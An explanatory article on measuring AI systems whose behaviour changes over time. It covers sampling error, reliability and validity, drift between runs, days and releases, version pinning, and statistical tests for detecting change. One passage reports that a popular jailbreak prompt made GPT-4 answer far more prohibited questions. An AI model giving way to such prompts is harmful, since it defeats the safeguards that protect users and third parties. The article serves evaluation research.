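# Repeated and multi-source evaluation of AI systems whose behaviour changes

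## What a one-time evaluation measures, and what it misses

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system does. An evaluator gives the system a set of prompts or tasks (the items), scores each response, and publishes the result, often as the percentage of items the system passed. Developers use these figures when deciding whether to release a model, and buyers use them when choosing one. Evaluators automate much of the work. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that they often use a language model, called a judge model, to grade the responses too.

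An AI evaluation usually produces a one-time report, which rests on a single occasion of testing. An occasion is one dated session of measurement and may contain many runs, each a single execution of a prompt or task. Readers mostly want to know how the system behaves now, and it may have changed since it was tested. Psychologists and examiners have long had a similar problem with people, whose scores can move because the person changed or because the test did. Their discipline, psychometrics, is the science of measuring properties that nobody can observe directly. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a growing body of work that applies it to language models.

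In an invented example, an evaluator tests a company's chat assistant in May on 200 safety items drawn from a large pool. Some items ask for help with something dangerous, and others only sound dangerous. The assistant passes 156 (78%). In August a second team draws 200 items from the same pool, and the assistant passes 148 (74%). Has the assistant become less safe?

### How far luck goes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. Another draw would have given another percentage even with the same assistant, and the standard error expresses how widely such percentages typically scatter. For a pass rate p on n items it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 2.9 points for May and 3.1 for August. If the two samples of items are independent, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference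 is

√(0.78 × 0.22/200 + 0.74 × 0.26/200) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

The 4-point drop is a little less than one standard error. An assistant that had not changed would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in three. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 12.4 points to a rise of 4.4, so the figures are also compatible with a serious decline.

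A test of this size could hardly have done better. Miller works through a nearly identical case in which two models answer the same 198 items. The smallest true difference the test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one run per item and 7.5 points with ten. On the same assumptions, detecting a 4-point difference with single runs would take about 2,200 items. Extra runs help only up to a point, because they average out the randomness in the answers but don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of items.

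Whether the choice of items should count as a source of error depends on the question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the pass rate on the items tested, from generalized accuracy, the pass rate across all similar items. If the company cares only about one fixed list of 200 items, it can estimate the pass rate as precisely as it likes by running the list enough times. A claim about safe behaviour in general must also account for the error from sampling the items.

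The August team could have measured the change more precisely by reusing the May items and comparing results item by item. Suppose the assistant failed 20 items that it had passed in May and passed 12 that it had failed. The net loss is still 8 items, but the standard error falls to 2.8 points. If it had instead lost 10 items and gained 2, the standard error would fall to 1.7 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for the 4-point drop.

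The standard error is also larger when test items are related. If the 200 items are 40 scenarios in five wordings each, they hold less information than 200 separate scenarios would. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error. The formula is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. It wrongly gives a standard error of zero for an assistant that passes all 200 items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For 200 passes out of 200, the Wilson interval extends down to 98.1%, so a true failure rate of almost 2% remains possible. The choice of formula makes little difference for scores between 70% and 80% on 200 items.

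Evaluators disagree about whether to make answers more repeatable by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, suggest using settings that minimise randomness and keeping them fixed across runs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness because doing so can change the behaviour being tested. In one worked example, the average score rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero. Miller's advice seems right for any assistant that the company serves at a higher temperature, because nobody uses the lower-temperature version. Keeping the temperature fixed across runs is sound whichever setting evaluators choose.

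### The score equation

Luck is only one candidate. The August team may have wrapped the items in a different prompt, or used a newer judge model. The company may have updated the assistant. Or the items may no longer measure what they measured in May. If a software vendor has since patched a flaw that features in several items, explaining the flaw was dangerous in May and is mostly harmless in August, yet the answer key still counts the explanation as a failure. One equation has room for all of these:

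score = latent value + systematic error + random error

A latent variable is a property, such as caution or ability, that an evaluator infers from scores and cannot observe directly. In the invented case, it is the assistant's tendency to handle risky requests properly, and the latent value is how strong that tendency is. Ye and colleagues define such properties in language models as systematic patterns of response, with no claim about an inner psychological state, and that definition is enough for the equation.

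The terms "systematic error" and "random error" come from metrology. The international vocabulary of measurement, produced by the joint committee JCGM, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and metrologists generally assume that it averages out to zero. A judge model that fails every borderline answer adds systematic error, while the chance selection of test items adds random error.

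Subtracting May from August gives

change in score = change in latent value + change in systematic error + change in random error.

The left side is −4. Ignoring chance, the assistant may be as cautious as before, with a stricter judge lowering the score by 4 points. Or the assistant may be 10 points worse, with a more lenient judge raising the score by 6. The two percentages fit both explanations equally well.

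Drift is a change over time in the distribution of a system's behaviour, as distinct from random differences between runs. It usually involves a change in latent value, but not always. For example, if an update makes answers longer and the judge favours long answers, the behaviour has drifted and the score has risen, even though the latent value, here caution, has not changed.

### Reliability and validity

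Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when someone repeats it. Researchers at Princeton University also use the word for the dependability of an AI agent, which is a property of the system rather than of the measurement. Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that no definition of a replication is universally correct, and that the investigator decides which conditions may vary, which determines what counts as error.

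Test-retest reliability is measured by giving the same test twice. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) had a judge model score 57 interactions twice under identical settings. The two passes gave the same risk level 88% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after discounting what chance would produce, was only 0.16. On a second score, for alignment with policy, exact agreement was slightly lower at 84%, but kappa was 0.79. High agreement with a low kappa arises when nearly all cases fall into one category, because the two passes would then often agree by chance. A safety test that the assistant nearly always passes could likewise show high agreement between runs without being reliable.

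Parallel-forms reliability is measured by giving a different but equivalent test. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) extends this to prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. Lin cites work in which a model's moral judgments shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". If the May and August teams formatted their items differently, the formatting alone could change the score.

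Inter-rater reliability measures how closely different raters agree when they score the same responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest was measurement error and disagreement, and the disagreement was systematic, following the raters' different clinical frameworks. Agreement also depends on the question. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), four raters coding research papers agreed well on which agreement statistic a paper had used (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on whether the paper had used it properly (0.54). Similarly, raters will probably agree more on whether an assistant refused than on whether it was right to refuse.

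All of these can look excellent in a one-time report without showing how the system behaves in August. Lee and Harris warn that a reliability figure from a single sitting tends to be too high because it leaves out variation between occasions. Retesting after three months has a different problem, because a test-retest figure is a sound measure of reliability only if the property stayed the same in between. If an assistant is updated between two tests, the second does not replicate the first, just as a reading of a person's mood does not replicate one taken a week earlier.

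Validity is how far the evidence supports the meaning and use that someone gives to a score. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from the American Educational Research Association, treats it as a property of a particular interpretation of the scores, not of the test itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can be highly reliable, reproducing the same score each time, while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure. If all 200 safety items are single questions in English, a perfectly repeatable score of 74% is weak evidence about safety in long conversations in Portuguese.

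Averaging over many runs and many item draws shrinks the random error towards zero, leaving the latent value plus systematic error. Classical test theory calls this long-run average the "true score". The name is unfortunate because the average includes any constant bias. Lee and Harris conclude that bias can damage validity without affecting reliability.

### What can change under one product name

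| What changes | Example between May and August | Where it enters the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The company switches to a newer model | Latent value |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | A new line tells the assistant to be brief | Latent value of the product; systematic error if the claim is about the bare model |
| Tools and memory | The assistant gains web search, or recalls earlier chats | As for the system prompt |
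| Serving software | The provider changes a safety filter or the routing of requests | As for the system prompt |
| User population | More teenagers sign up | Neither on a fixed test, but the score predicts less about actual use |
| Test items | The team draws, rewords or replaces items | Systematic error from difficulty or meaning; random error from the draw |
| Raters | The team adopts a new judge model or new grading instructions | Systematic error |

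A new system prompt can change the assistant people use even when its weights stay the same, which makes it harder to compare two sets of weights. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a claim is about the assistant or its weights before treating a difference in results as an error.

An AI system can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI offers developers a model under the name chat-latest, which refers to a model currently used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released new versions under that name on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. An evaluator who tested chat-latest on 10 May and again on 10 August would have compared the first of these versions with the fourth. ChatGPT also kept its name when GPT-5.6 Sol began to roll out there on 9 July, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

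The standard remedy is a pinned version, a model version that the provider says it will not change. It has its own identifier, which often contains a date. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights and configuration behind each identifier, including newer identifiers without a date, but short aliases for some older models do move to the newest version. Anthropic also warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the weights stay fixed, and says such an update is the most likely cause if behaviour shifts under a previously stable identifier. OpenAI made such a change on 13 March 2026, when it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told developers that some results might improve.

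Pinning also applies only to the model, so the company that builds an assistant on a pinned version can still rewrite its system prompt or add a tool after the evaluation. Even within one evaluation session, text left over from earlier items can influence later answers, so McKinney and colleagues suggest sending each case as a separate request with no shared history.

Evaluation tools can also be discontinued. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Evals platform, where developers had built tests and graders; its *Deprecations* page gave the date as 30 November. A team that ran its May test there would need new tools to repeat it a year later, and would have to show that the new tools score the same way.

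### What a repeat can settle, and what a second source can

If the company will pay for more work, running the August test again in the same week would show how much the score moves by chance. If the May model is still available as a pinned version, the team can also run it in August beside the current one, with the same surrounding setup, items and judge. Any bias that affects both scores equally then cancels out when the team compares them. A fair comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that versions with the same latent value have the same distribution of scores. Testing on more dates would show whether 74% was a dip or part of a decline, and a design that varies prompts, judges and dates separately can estimate how much of the variation comes from each (its variance component).

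Repeating an evaluation will not expose an error that is the same every time. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI system graded the handwritten exams of 15 students twice. The two sets of totals agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96 out of 1. Both runs were also more generous than the human grader in the same systematic way, and a third would very likely have been too. The researchers detected this bias because they had human grades for comparison.

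Those grades were a second source. A source is a distinct origin of evidence about a system, such as its self-report, a human rater, a judge model or a count of what it did. A second source can reveal a systematic error, but it does not identify which source is wrong. When two Anthropic models rated the same 3,666 work tasks in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), their ratings correlated at 0.76, but one model's ratings were 8.6 points higher on average. That gap does not show which model was closer to the truth. Agreement is not conclusive either, since two judge models with similar training may share a bias.

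For the invented assistant, a safety specialist could read 50 of the August transcripts without seeing the judge model's verdicts. That would test whether 74% is a fair mark for August, but it would not check the May figure or show whether the assistant had changed. To measure change, the May team would need to have kept its transcripts, and the specialist would need to mark both sets without knowing the dates. Even then, with 50 independently drawn items from each month and pass rates like the judge's, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.5 points, so the specialist would have to read many more transcripts to detect a 4-point drop reliably.

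## How much AI behaviour changes between assessments

The invented assistant's 4-point drop in three months is worrying only if such systems' scores normally change by less than that. Researchers have measured how much they change over intervals ranging from one run to the next up to several releases. The variation between two runs on the same afternoon will also be present between a run in May and a run in August, mixed with any real change.

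### Between runs

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent everyday prompts 20 or 30 times each to two small models, gpt-4o-mini on OpenAI's servers and llama3.1-8b on a local machine. The main measure was the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. At temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next word, this ratio was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, or roughly seven and three distinct answers in 30 runs. Slightly rewording the prompt raised the ratios to 0.57 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run of either model produced a distinct answer.

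Nicholson calls this variation "drift", but it would occur in a system that never changed, so it belongs with random differences between runs. The measure also exaggerates what an evaluator would notice, since two answers that differ by one word count as different. At temperature zero, the answers shared most of their words (an average overlap of 0.89 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.97 for llama3.1-8b, where 1 means the same set of words). Word overlap doesn't show whether any of the differences would have turned a pass into a fail.

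In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured what models chose, regardless of how they worded their answers. Each model chose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise, and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. They presented each of the eleven choices 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the model values the same as the gamble. A model that maximises its expected payoff is indifferent at 10 tokens, but the method gives about 9.5 because the sure payments rise in whole tokens.

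Across repeated runs of the same prompt, the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. The researchers then varied details that should not matter: the order of the two options, the answer format, the wording, and whether the eleven choices came together or one at a time. They also added sentences irrelevant to the bet. Across these changes, the certainty equivalent shifted by at most 0.185 tokens for the first three models. For Opus 5, it shifted by 0.95 tokens when the two options were swapped, three times the model's run-to-run standard deviation, and by 1.46 when the choices came one at a time. Mikaelson and colleagues label the standard deviations "stability" and at one point describe Opus 5 as the more stable model, but a higher standard deviation means less stability, so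 Opus 5 was the least stable of the four.

Models may answer this item consistently largely because they calculate the answer. In a series of full-size OpenAI models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, while the spreads mostly shrank. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly compute the expected value, which stays the same however someone phrases the question. This stability doesn't extend to every other choice. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about a gamble worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value. In realistic scenarios, rewording also shifted models' answers more when they had no clear rule to apply than when they faced a hard threshold, such as a bridge closing. An evaluator therefore can't assume that run-to-run variation measured on one simple item will hold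 for safety items that call for judgement.

### Between hours and weekdays

The time of testing might affect a model's score if the provider's servers are busier on, say, Tuesday afternoon than on Sunday night. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such an effect by asking a pinned version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question had four statements about batteries and bulbs, one of them true, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly. The mean score over 6,930 answers was 0.63 out of 1, with no significant upward or downward trend.

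Tschisgale and Wulff then searched for rhythms with Fourier analysis, which splits an evenly spaced series of measurements into smooth waves, each with its own period and height. A tall wave with a period of 24 hours would mean that the score rises and falls once a day. Since chance alone produces some wave at every period, they shuffled the series 1,000 times, which destroys any rhythm but keeps the same scores. They counted a wave as significant if it was taller than the wave with the same period in 95% of the shuffled series.

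Six waves passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they explained 20.3% of the variance of the time series and made the expected score swing by up to 0.139 points on the scale from 0 to 1. There was no peak at 24 hours, which is unexpected for a daily rhythm. Tschisgale and Wulff explain that if the daily rhythm is stronger on some days of the week than on others, a wave with one cycle per day is multiplied by a wave with one cycle per week. The product has frequencies of 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day, or periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 21-hour period matches an observed peak. The closest peak to 28 hours is at 30.9 hours, a gap the researchers attribute to the limited resolution of the analysis.

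Noise is a simpler explanation that the published figures don't rule out. The analysis covered 88 frequencies and apparently applied the 5% threshold to each without correcting for multiple comparisons. If so, a series with no rhythm would produce an average of 4.4 "significant" frequencies, so finding six is not strong evidence of a rhythm.

The size of the variance raises the same doubt. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26. If the system never changed and the answers were independent, averages of ten would have a variance of

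0.26²/10 ≈ 0.0068.

The variance of the actual series, calculated from the published strengths of the waves, is about 0.0069. Random differences between runs can therefore account for nearly all of it. Because a variance estimated from about 700 points is uncertain, a real rhythm might still account for 10%, but 20% looks too high.

Even if the rhythm in this series is real, it might occur only with the question about batteries. In a test of 200 items, rises and falls on single items would largely cancel out unless most items rose and fell together. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest, but did not test, that providers may save computing power at busy times, for example by routing requests to compressed models. This could well affect many items at once. A model running on the researchers' own machine, with no other users, would be a good comparison, because a rhythm caused by server load should disappear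 there. The finding of no trend is more secure, though it also concerns only one question and one model.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend that evaluators spread runs evenly over a full week. The evidence for a rhythm is too weak to require this, but a team that already plans many runs can do it with little extra effort.

### Between days, weeks and months

In an early test-retest study, *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) gave personality questionnaires to GPT-3 twice in December 2022, five days apart. For a later version of the paper, they tested six more models in June 2024, again twice and five days apart. For each of 21 scales, they calculated intraclass correlations, which reach 1 when a model gives every item the same rating both times. Agreement was at least fair on 17 scales for Llama 3 and 16 for GPT-4o, but on only six for GPT-4 and five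 for Gemini. On one measure of conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for GPT-4.

Bodroža and colleagues report that the models received no updates between the two occasions. The low figures therefore probably reflect differences between runs, and a repeat on the same day might have produced figures just as low. Some of the zeros arise because a model that gives almost every item in a scale the same rating can get a coefficient of zero even when it repeats its ratings, as also happens with kappa.

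To separate day-to-day changes in behaviour from variation between runs, a study needs several runs on each of many days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) did this from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Twice a day, five chatbot configurations scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Gemini and the three Claude configurations, and by 0.55 for Mistral.

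Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of this to the order of the actions, which changed daily but not within a day, although the design can't fully separate the effect of order from that of the passing day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points for four of the five configurations, all except Mistral, which is about as much as it grew between consecutive days.

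The averages conceal some sudden changes:

- **Mistral.** On 27 September the provider moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat product. The average size of the scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50 points and average confidence from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and both stayed down. In the interface, the main sign that day was a renamed option.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.** On six days the model gave August 2026 as the date when its knowledge ended, where it usually gave January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the hypothetical reforms, a second set of items, as less beneficial.
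- **Claude Opus 5.** On five days between 15 and 21 September the model became much more neutral. At its high effort setting, the share of actions that it scored as zero was 8.0%, against 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. It then returned to normal, on the day that Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

Vasilyev picked out the five unusual Opus days after looking at the data, which would normally make the result suspect. Comparing all days before the release with all days from the release onwards avoids that problem, and still showed significant differences on 11 of 12 measures across the two effort settings. The cause is unknown. A team that tested Opus 5 only on 16 September would have described an unusually neutral model. If it had tested again on 23 September, it would have reported the model's return to normal as a change.

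These results concern consumer chat products, so they don't show that any model's weights changed. Statistical tests can help an evaluator detect whether a model has changed.

Over longer periods, the world changes too, so a chatbot with web search should answer some questions about an election differently in November than in July. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, therefore separated questions whose answers should follow events from questions whose answers should stay much the same. If answers to the second kind shift, the system has probably changed. Almost every day from July to November 2024, they asked 12 models over 12,000 questions, built from 573 originals and 22 variations in wording or context.

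Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild, but they persisted across questions. The study tracked them with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. Embeddings can show that answers have changed, but not whether they have become better or worse. Studies like this have to record answers as they appear. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that researchers usually can't find out later what a chatbot told voters.

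In the longest of these series, *Changing Tunes* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, more so for certain topics and models, and the shifts often coincided with new versions. The models also hedged more over time, and the two trends may be connected. If the earlier answers leaned slightly to the left, more hedging would move them towards the centre, which would count as a move to the right on a left-right scale even though the answers expressed no new opinion. In a study this long, researchers also have to check that any model they use to ask the questions or score the answers has not drifted itself.

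An AI system's total score can stay the same between assessments while its results on individual tasks change. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) asked two AI tools to classify 12 school mathematics tasks by how much thinking they demand, and repeated the test seven weeks later. Gemini classified seven tasks (58%) correctly each time. But the second time it got three of the original seven wrong and three others right, so half of its results had changed. Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash between the two tests. Coteach, a tool for mathematics teachers, fell from nine correct to six by losing four tasks and gaining one.

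The data are too limited to support either of Fox and colleagues' conclusions, that Gemini showed task-level drift and that Coteach lost capability. The comparison appears to rest on one answer per task on each occasion, and a model that answers six tasks inconsistently could produce Gemini's pattern without any update. If five of Coteach's tasks had switched between correct and incorrect at random, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur three times in eight. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt on the second occasion returned Coteach's score to nine correct, so the prompt made as much difference to the score as the seven weeks between tests. Running each task several times on both occasions would have shown which results had really changed.

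### Between releases

Behaviour is likely to change more when a developer replaces one model with the next, yet buyers may still apply the old model's safety score to the new one. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores still hold after such a replacement. The study gave the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks to 12 models, three successive generations from each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). The benchmarks covered truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and the refusal of safe or unsafe requests. Each model answered every item under three prompt templates, and its score was the average over the three.

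Four model lines, five benchmarks and two steps between generations gave 40 changes in score. The average change was 8.0 percentage points, ignoring direction. Nineteen of the changes (47.5%) were declines, so newer models did not reliably score higher.

When an average ignores the direction of each difference, random rises and falls don't cancel, so the average would be above zero even if nothing had changed. Fan and colleagues estimated how large it would be using a no-drift reference, which assumes that the three generations of a line are equally good. For each line, benchmark and template, they pooled the answers of all three generations to get one pass rate. They then simulated new scores for each generation by drawing every answer at random with that pass rate, averaged the scores across templates, and calculated the same 40 differences. Over 5,000 repetitions, the average difference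 was 2.2 points.

The three Yi models show roughly where this figure comes from. On the benchmark of social bias called BBQ they scored 40.8%, 56.3% and 63.5%, which pools to about 53.5%. With 200 items, a score at that level has a standard error of

√(0.535 × 0.465/200) ≈ 3.5 points.

Averaging three independent templates reduces this to 2.0, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.9. Ignoring sign, such a difference is typically about 0.8 times its standard error, or 2.3 points. The actual changes were 15.5 and 7.2 points.

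Fan and colleagues advise against reading 8.0 against 2.2 as a significance test, even though only one simulation in a thousand exceeded 3.3, because the simulation wrongly treats all the answers as independent. All the models faced the same items, which reduces the noise in a comparison between them and makes the simulated reference too high. The three templates also put the same items to each model, so their errors are probably related and averaging removes less noise than the simulation assumes, which makes the reference too low. Working out the net effect would require the answers to each item, which the researchers did not keep.

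The reference is still useful as a yardstick. In the extreme case where the three templates always gave identical results, averaging them would remove no noise and the reference would rise to just under 4 points, still only half of the observed 8.0. Nor would a proper test add much. These are different models with different training, so nobody seriously believes that they are all equally good, and the interesting question is how far apart they are. (Subtracting 2.2 from 8.0 does not answer it, since noise and real change do not simply add up.)

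The 8.0-point average also combines model lines that changed by very different amounts. In the published scores, the mean change is 3.7 points for Mistral and 11.3 for Qwen, whose score on a truthfulness benchmark rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. Increases in model size explain some of the changes elsewhere but not the overall pattern, since the average change is still 7.7 points across the five steps where size stayed constant.

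Some of the measured change may still come from the test. The audit limited every answer to 64 tokens, or about 50 words. Under one template, the model had to reason first, and the last option letter in its answer counted as its choice. A newer model that reasons at greater length could reach the limit before giving its choice and lose points. Four of the five benchmarks were also non-standard versions, and no model had more than 12 billion parameters. The audit is good evidence against assuming that a model's score applies to its successor, but its 8.0-point figure does not estimate how much a large commercial system changes with each release.

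### Changed behaviour and changed ability

The best-known study of change between versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models have long been superseded, but the dispute over the study is still useful for interpreting a drop in a score.

Chen and colleagues compared versions and also ran the same version twice, a check worth copying. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the questions changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so random differences between runs could explain only a small part of the change. On 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak, a prompt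 written to get around a model's safeguards, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers gave 500 prime numbers to GPT-4 and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, and Scientific American reported the figures in an article titled *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They argued that neither version could do the task and that only the default guess had changed.

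Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. Their revised results, split by the type of number, look like this:

| Version | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

The two sides agree about June, since a version that answers "composite" to nearly everything scores about 50% on a balanced test. Their March results seem to conflict, because GPT-4 recognised 70% of the composites in one test and hardly any in the other. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from a range where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and more than half are even. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30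 to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version apparently spotted many easy composites and guessed "prime" for the hard ones.

GPT-4's accuracy on those 1,000 questions fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version, but this is weak evidence that the model had lost an ability. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version did so, averaging 638 characters per response, while the June version usually gave a bare answer of about four characters. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap appeared only when the March version wrote out its steps.

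The two sides disagree about the quality of the steps in the March answers. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of these answers and judged the logic mostly sound, apart from some arithmetic mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model listed the possible factors without actually dividing by them. Showing a loss of ability would have required prompting the June version to work through the steps and finding that it still failed. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability and that users just needed slightly different prompts to bring it out.

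A safety test can mislead in the same way. If the invented assistant's test contained only dangerous requests, an update that made the assistant refuse everything would raise its score to 100%. Because the test also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the evaluator can detect such an update by reporting separate pass rates for the dangerous and harmless requests.

In the coding test, GPT-4's score fell even though it had become better at solving the problems. Chen and colleagues gave it 50 easy programming problems, asked for code only, and submitted each reply unedited to an automatic checker. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Despite the instruction, the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the checker could not run. After the researchers removed everything that was not code, the pass rate was 52% for March and 70%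 for June. Someone copying the code by hand would have noticed an improvement, but most replies would have failed for a company whose software ran them automatically.

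## Deciding when to measure again

An evaluator who knows that a system may change can schedule the next assessment after a sign of change, or at a set interval whether or not there is one.

The easiest way to learn that a system has changed is from the provider's announcement, but providers announce changes unevenly. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight kept a changelog, but only two flagged changes that affected safety. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the safety report. An outside evaluator therefore often has to look for changes in the system's outputs.

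### The two-sample question

Suppose an evaluator collects answers to the same prompts in May and in August, with the same settings. Call the distribution of possible answers P in May and Q in August. The evaluator wants to know whether P = Q, but has only a sample from each.

The two samples will differ even if the system hasn't changed, because answers vary between runs. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the distance between the samples and estimate how large it could get by chance. A permutation test provides that estimate. The evaluator pools all the answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If 2% of the shuffled splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.02. If the evaluator raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05, about 5% of tests on an unchanged system will give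 a false alarm.

The power of a test is its chance of raising an alarm when the system has changed. It depends on the size of the change, the number of answers and the measure of distance. The three methods below differ mainly in what they measure.

### Comparing passages of text

Model Equality Testing, from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, needs only the text that any paying user receives. In the main simulations, the researchers took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked a model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), about ten times per fragment. They scored the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between two samples is then

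average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If both samples come from the same distribution, answers from different samples are as similar as answers from the same sample, and the result is close to zero.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered in known ways. Some were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save money. Others carried a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that makes the text identifiable later. The median power was 77.4%. The test also detected fine-tuning (further training) more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. At this sample size, it usually missed the mildest form of quantisation, from full precision to 16 bits.

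In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each a single provider's service meant to run one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. An evaluator can look for change over time by comparing an endpoint's answers with an earlier sample from the same endpoint instead of with those of a reference model. Each audit cost less than $1, but running one every hour would be expensive.

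### Tracking log-probabilities

Before a language model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could pick. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, which give far more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token of output with its log-probabilities. These vary between identical requests, partly because servers process each request together with other people's, so the researchers repeated the request and calculated each token's mean log-probability. To compare two periods, they averaged the absolute differences between these means and used a permutation test to calculate the p-value.

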